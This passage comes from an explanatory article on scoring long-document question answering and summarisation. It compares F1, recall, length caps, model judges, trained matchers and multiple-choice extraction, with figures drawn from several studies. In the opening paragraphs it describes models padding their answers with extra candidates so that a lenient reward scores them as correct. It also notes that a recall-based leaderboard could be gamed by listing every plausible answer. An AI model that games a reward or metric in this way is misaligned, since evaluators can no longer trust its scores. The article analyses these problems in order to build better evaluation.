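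*ZeroSearch* (2025) had a similar problem in early experiments, when its model wrote very long answers that were more likely to contain the right one. The paper calls the reward exact match, but exact match would score such answers zero, so the reward was probably some form of substring match. The researchers replaced it with F1.

F1 seems to prevent extreme padding. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), answers were only 18% longer on average under an F1 reward than under exact match. The model trained on exact match scored higher on both metrics, which contradicts *R1-Searcher*'s finding that F1 is the better reward.

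Developers can adjust their prompts or training after seeing benchmark results, even though the model doesn't learn from its test score as it would from a training reward. If a leaderboard used recall, developers could gain points by telling the model to list every plausible answer.

### Length caps and precision terms

A length cap limits how many candidates an answer can contain, but only a tight cap stops short lists, since even ten words leave room for five two-word places. A cap tight enough to exclude a second candidate would also exclude most full sentences. If longer answers score 0, it would penalise surplus words more harshly than the original metric does. Counting only the first ten words is little better. In Alpaca's answer about *Big Fish*, "Ars Nova Theater" comes after 13 other words, so recall would fall from 1 to 0. A loose cap of perhaps 50 words is more useful, because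 it stops a model from copying out pages of text without affecting ordinary sentences.

Another option is to keep precision in the formula but give it less weight. The general version of F1 is

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × *m* / (β² × *r* + *a*)

where *a*, *r* and *m* are again the numbers of words in the answer, in the reference and in common. Setting β to 1 gives F1, and larger values give recall more weight. For a correct 12-word answer to a question with a two-word reference, the score rises from 0.29 to 0.50 when β is 2. But the three seven-word answers in the table above all rise together, from 0.44 to 0.67.

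Neither a choice of β nor a cap can separate the three, because *a*, *r* and *m* are the same for all of them. A formula based only on these counts can raise or lower the penalty for surplus words, but it can't distinguish harmless words from a second guess or a denial. How much weight to give precision depends on which error matters more in a particular test.

A scoring program that is also given the question can ignore words that already appear in it. "One Direction are from London, England" would then score 1 under F1, while the list of three places would stay at 0.44. However, the denial's score would rise to 0.57, and in the question about *Dracula* and *Pistacia* the program would delete the correct answer. The 2023 study ignored question words in a different metric, which measures how much of a response comes from the supplied passages, and this lowered the metric's correlation with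 human marks by about six points.

An evaluator can instead score every answer by recall and read only those that contain the whole reference plus other words. In *SanSi*, the evaluator would have read about one answer in six, and the grader had accepted all but 4.4% of those. For a chat model that nearly always writes full sentences, the evaluator would have to read most of the answers that count as correct under recall.

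## Model judges and fixed-choice questions

Many evaluators have a model judge read the answers, because a careful reader can usually tell a harmless sentence from a second guess or a denial, which they cannot do using word counts. Others have the model being tested choose from a list instead of answering freely.

### What the judge reads

A judge for long-document questions normally receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the document. It therefore checks the model's answer against the reference rather than the document. Sending a whole novel with every answer would be expensive, and the judge might misread it just as the tested model might.

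Judging short factual answers without the source text seems to lose little accuracy. Bulian and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether an answer could replace the reference answer. It was right 89.3% of the time when it saw only the two answers, 90.7% with the question added, and 89.5% with the source paragraph as well. In a random sample of 100 cases, only two or three required a close look at the paragraph. Questions about a novel are more likely to have several defensible answers. If the annotator recorded only one, a judge without the novel will probably reject the others.

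Yen and colleagues use GPT-4o to grade NarrativeQA answers for fluency and correctness. Fluency is 0 if the answer is incoherent or repetitive and 1 otherwise. Correctness runs from 0 to 3, and the score is 100 × fluency × correctness / 3.

| Correctness | Meaning | Score if fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incorrect | 0 |
| 1 | Partly correct | 33 |
| 2 | Correct but not fully relevant | 67 |
| 3 | Correct and relevant | 100 |

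"Oscar is Dana's son" should score 100 against the reference "her son", although its F1 is only 0.33. An answer that goes on to describe the rest of the plot might score 67. This deduction does not grow with each extra word, but it can still change a ranking. If one model is right on 60% of the questions and never adds irrelevant material, while another is right on 80% but always adds it, the first scores 60 and the second 53. An evaluator who wants to measure only understanding could give marks of 2 and 3 the same credit.

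### Judging summaries claim by claim

For summaries, Yen and colleagues split the reference summary into short factual claims. GPT-4o checks whether the model's summary supports each claim, which gives recall, and whether the reference supports each sentence of the model's summary, which gives precision. The final score is the F1 of the two, multiplied by a fluency score of 0 or 1.

Suppose a summary supports 12 of 20 claims, and the reference supports 8 of the summary's 10 sentences. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8 and F1 is 0.69. If the model adds five true sentences about events that the reference omits, precision falls to 0.53 and F1 to 0.56. Extra facts therefore still lower the score, but extra words within a supported sentence do not.

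The researchers compared GPT-4o's decisions with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On summaries of novels, kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. These figures support the scheme for scoring summaries, but not the NarrativeQA scores.

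The judge also distinguished between models with similar ROUGE-L scores. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher ROUGE-L than GPT-4o on both summary datasets (24.7 to 23.8 and 17.3 to 17.0). The judge scored GPT-4o much higher on both (53.5 to 38.8 and 32.9 to 15.3). A GPT-4o judge might favour its own family, but it gave Gemini 1.5 Pro higher scores than GPT-4o on both datasets.

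The judge's scores also changed more plausibly with input length. A model given much more of a book should be able to summarise it better. When GPT-4o's input limit was raised from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its judged score rose by 10.5 points on one dataset and 19.3 on the other, while its ROUGE-L score rose by less than two points on each. Extra words probably explain little of the disagreement between ROUGE and the judge, because the summary prompts included a length instruction.

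### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Researchers have often found that small changes in a prompt alter models' scores and rankings. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts per benchmark. Some of the NarrativeQA prompts framed the task as a quiz show, a court deposition or a military briefing, but all asked for a short answer. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

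For each pair of prompts, the researchers compared the two rankings of the models using Spearman's correlation, then averaged the results. The table leaves out SimpleQA, which had no rigid scoring method to compare.

| Benchmark | Rigid method | Correlation, rigid method | Correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Probability of each option | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Probability of each option | 0.42 | 0.74 |
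| GPQA Diamond | Probability of each option | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | F1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and algebraic comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first four rows each compare four models. For NarrativeQA, these were the models that could read enough text. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and swapping both the top two and the bottom two lowers it to 0.6. Two NarrativeQA prompts therefore typically differed by about two swaps under F1 and by less than one under the judge. (The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for F1, which would make the improvement larger.)

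The three multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because both the way of answering and the scoring changed. The rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options, while the judge marked a written response. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a scorer does not have to be a language model as long as it accepts different forms of the same answer.

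Some of the sensitivity to the prompt was real. Three students marked the answers GPT-4.1-mini gave to 50 NarrativeQA questions under all 12 prompts. All 12 answers received the same verdict on 66% of the questions. The verdicts differed on the rest, although inconsistent marking may account for some of these cases.

Of all the benchmarks, the judge agreed least with the students' majority verdict on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.67. But the students agreed with one another only slightly more (0.69, on a version of kappa for several markers), so some of the answers were probably hard to mark. Stable rankings can also be wrong, since a judge that always favoured the wordiest model would produce very stable rankings.

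### When the judge favours long answers

F1 penalises wordy models, but a judge that accepts too many long answers can favour them. Suppose model A gives short answers and is right 60% of the time, while model B gives long ones and is right 56% of the time. The judge accepts every correct answer, 3% of the short wrong answers and 13% of the long wrong ones. Model A then scores 61.2 and model B 61.7. The 13% is realistic, because GPT-4 accepted wrong responses at about that rate in the 2023 study of recall. Its verdicts still followed human marks more closely than recall did.

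The risk depends partly on what the judge has to decide. A judge choosing the better of two answers, as An and colleagues' judges did, can favour the more detailed one. GPT-3.5 still seemed to do so despite their instruction not to reward details absent from the reference, and that instruction does not require judges to penalise a second guess. Judges that rate summaries may also favour length, which could explain why ratings kept rising after ROUGE had peaked in the 2025 summary comparison.

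A judge that only decides whether an answer matches a reference has less room for such preferences. In 2026 Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the verdicts of one such judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, with 3,212 human ones. The verdicts differed in 80 cases, and the researchers attributed 22% of these (about 18 cases, or 0.6% of the total) to long responses with several intermediate or partial answers. The rate could be much higher for an individual wordy model.

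They also asked models questions about short passages, either with no format instruction or with an instruction to end with an exact quotation from the passage. Average accuracy was 4 to 11 points higher without the instruction on the four datasets, but slightly lower without it on multiple-choice tests, where only the chosen option matters. The instruction to quote may have made the answers worse, or the automatic marking may have been too generous to long answers that happened to include the right words. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

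An evaluator can check for length bias by having people mark a sample of short and long answers, then comparing how often the judge accepts wrong answers of each kind. The judge's overall agreement with people can hide the bias, especially if most of the answers are correct.

### Choosing and paying for a judge

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, had people mark 3,000 answers from five models to questions from five datasets. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 83.6% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B only 56.2%. The paper's figures imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have matched the human verdicts more often than Llama did.

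Balamurali and Cheng blame Llama's poor performance as a judge on the requirement to reply with a single 1 or 0, which they say left it no room to reason. GPT-4o worked well under the same restriction. In the 2026 tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, letting judges reason first did not improve their accuracy. A small model may need a different prompt, but letting it reason first does not always help.

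Training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee good results either. On HotpotQA, the largest JudgeLM model, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with the labels on only 42.2% of the answers, compared with 75.6% for ordinary text matching. JudgeLM scores answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above 5 as correct, so a poor cut-off may partly explain the low agreement.

Capable judges can agree closely on easy comparisons. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. They did not repeat the comparison on NarrativeQA. A lenient judge may change scores a lot when answers are free-form; Singh found a 27.5-point gap between a judge and F1. Evaluators should publish the judge's prompt and exact version, and rescore all the models if either changes.

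The extra computation is a weaker objection to model judges for long documents than for short questions. If the tested model reads 128,000 tokens and the judge reads 500, the judge processes less than half a percent as much text. Judging summaries claim by claim takes more computation, as does scoring thousands of answers repeatedly during training.

### Cheaper matchers

A matcher is a small model trained only to compare an answer with a reference. BEM, a classifier by Bulian and colleagues, is an early example. They trained it on 9,090 human ratings of SQuAD answers, with a definition of equivalence that allows useful additions but not misleading or excessive ones. On test answers that did not exactly match the reference, BEM agreed with the human ratings 89.7% of the time. F1 agreed with them 76.0% of the time when the pass mark was 0.5, and 82.9% with the best pass mark from the training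 data.

BEM was trained on short answers copied from a paragraph, not on chat replies. Bulian and colleagues found that it tends to accept answers with extra details, which a generative model may have invented. This avoids penalising full-sentence answers, but it also means BEM can accept answers that contain errors.

Balamurali and Cheng instead used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. If the reference is "Oscar is Dana's son", the answer "Oscar is Dana's baby son" should pass because it implies the reference. An answer that leaves out part of the reference should fail because it doesn't imply all of it. A correct answer with a false claim added may pass, because it still implies the reference.

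They combined the entailment probability, *e*, with a substring match, *s*, which is 1 or 0:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*e* + *w*₂*s*)))

The program learned the two weights from separate HotpotQA questions and accepted an answer if the result exceeded 0.5. These are the results on the 3,000 answers:

| Method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| F1 of at least 0.5 | 28.5 |
| Accept every answer (calculated) | 73 |
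| BEM | 82.3 |
| Entailment alone | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 |
| Entailment and substring match | 84.5 |

The abstract gives 89.9% for the combined method, but the results do not support that figure. The method still did about as well as GPT-4o at a much lower cost. Its F1 result is very low because most of the answers were correct but long, and nearly all of them failed under F1.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a newer matcher, BERT-as-a-Judge, on about a million answers that Nemotron had labelled. The matcher has 210 million parameters and takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. The table shows how often it and three alternatives agreed with Nemotron's labels on questions about short passages.

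| Method | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and ROUGE-L | 75.6 | 72.3 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 14B as judge | 86.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B as judge | 89.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The matcher did best on HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, whose training questions were used to train it. Gemma did better on CoQA and DROP, which the matcher was not trained on. The comparison also favours the matcher because its training labels came from the same model as the test labels. Still, the matcher did much better than ROUGE-L on all four datasets.

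A matcher's accuracy also depends on the form of the answers it was trained on. On passage answers with no required format, a version trained on formatted answers was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers. None of these matchers has had a comparable test on questions about whole books, so an evaluator should check a sample by hand before using one for such questions.

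### Which models leave the program without an answer

The same study shows why a matcher should score every answer and not only those that a program fails to read. The program used a search pattern, or regex, to take whatever followed the words "Final answer:". This is how often it found nothing, in percent:

| Model | HotpotQA | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 26.0 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
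| EuroLLM 1.7B | 16.3 | 94.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 28.9 | 9.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5 | 2.6 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.3 |

Larger models usually followed the format more often, but Llama 3 70B left out the label on nearly all the MATH problems. It had solved most of them, and the missing labels alone lowered its score by 71.5 points. Llama 3 1B broke the format almost as often but lost only 25.5 points, because fewer of its uncounted answers were correct.

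On passage questions, using BERT-as-a-Judge only when the regex found no answer raised agreement with the labels from 73.0% to 75.2%. Using it on every answer raised agreement to 89.2%. Most of the errors came from answers that the regex had found but ROUGE-L had misjudged.

### Fixed-choice questions

Fixed-choice questions, such as those in LongBench v2, list the possible answers and ask for a letter. Synonyms and sentence length no longer affect the comparison with the reference. Scoring needs no judge, but a program still has to find the letter in the model's response.

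Scoring can fail even when the regex finds text after the label. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the regex failed on only 0.1% of Qwen3 32B's MMLU responses, yet the model's score was 27.9 points below its accuracy. The program required an exact match with the letter, so a likely cause is responses such as "B) Paris", which add the option's text to the right letter. Across six multiple-choice tests, this kind of scoring lowered the model's rank by an average of about 18 places out of 36.

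Long-document tests can have the same problem. Yen and colleagues group three tasks into one category, consisting of NarrativeQA, free-answer questions about novels, and multiple-choice questions about novels. At 128,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.6 in this category, the lowest of 22 models, although it scored 94.7 on finding specific items at the same length. If the category score is a simple average of the three tasks, Claude's multiple-choice accuracy was at most 37.8%, which would require scores of zero on the other two. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 40% on the multiple-choice questions. Format failures or refusals are a more likely explanation for Claude's low score than poor reading.

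Evaluators can avoid searching a response for the answer letter by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. But this changes what they measure, because the model can't reason in writing first. Average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9% with this method and 62.0% when models wrote a response. The method is also sensitive to how the options are presented. Hua and colleagues report that changing the labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge.

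Guessing creates a different problem. If a model knows the answer to a share *c* of four-option questions and guesses randomly on the rest, its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) / 4

If a model guesses at random among four choices whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 50% means it knows only a third of the answers. Guessing also shrinks the difference between models, so a 10-point lead in knowledge becomes a 7.5-point lead in the score. On LongBench v2's 503 questions, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 4.4 points, which makes small leads hard to confirm.

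A response without a readable letter earns no marks, so a model that refuses to choose when it has not found the relevant passage may score lower than one that guesses. A score well below 25% on four-option questions is a strong sign that the scoring program cannot read the answers or that the model is declining to give them.

The options also make the task easier in ways unrelated to format. A model may recognise an answer it could not have produced, or rule out implausible options without using the document. An evaluator can estimate this effect by asking the same questions without the document and comparing the two scores.
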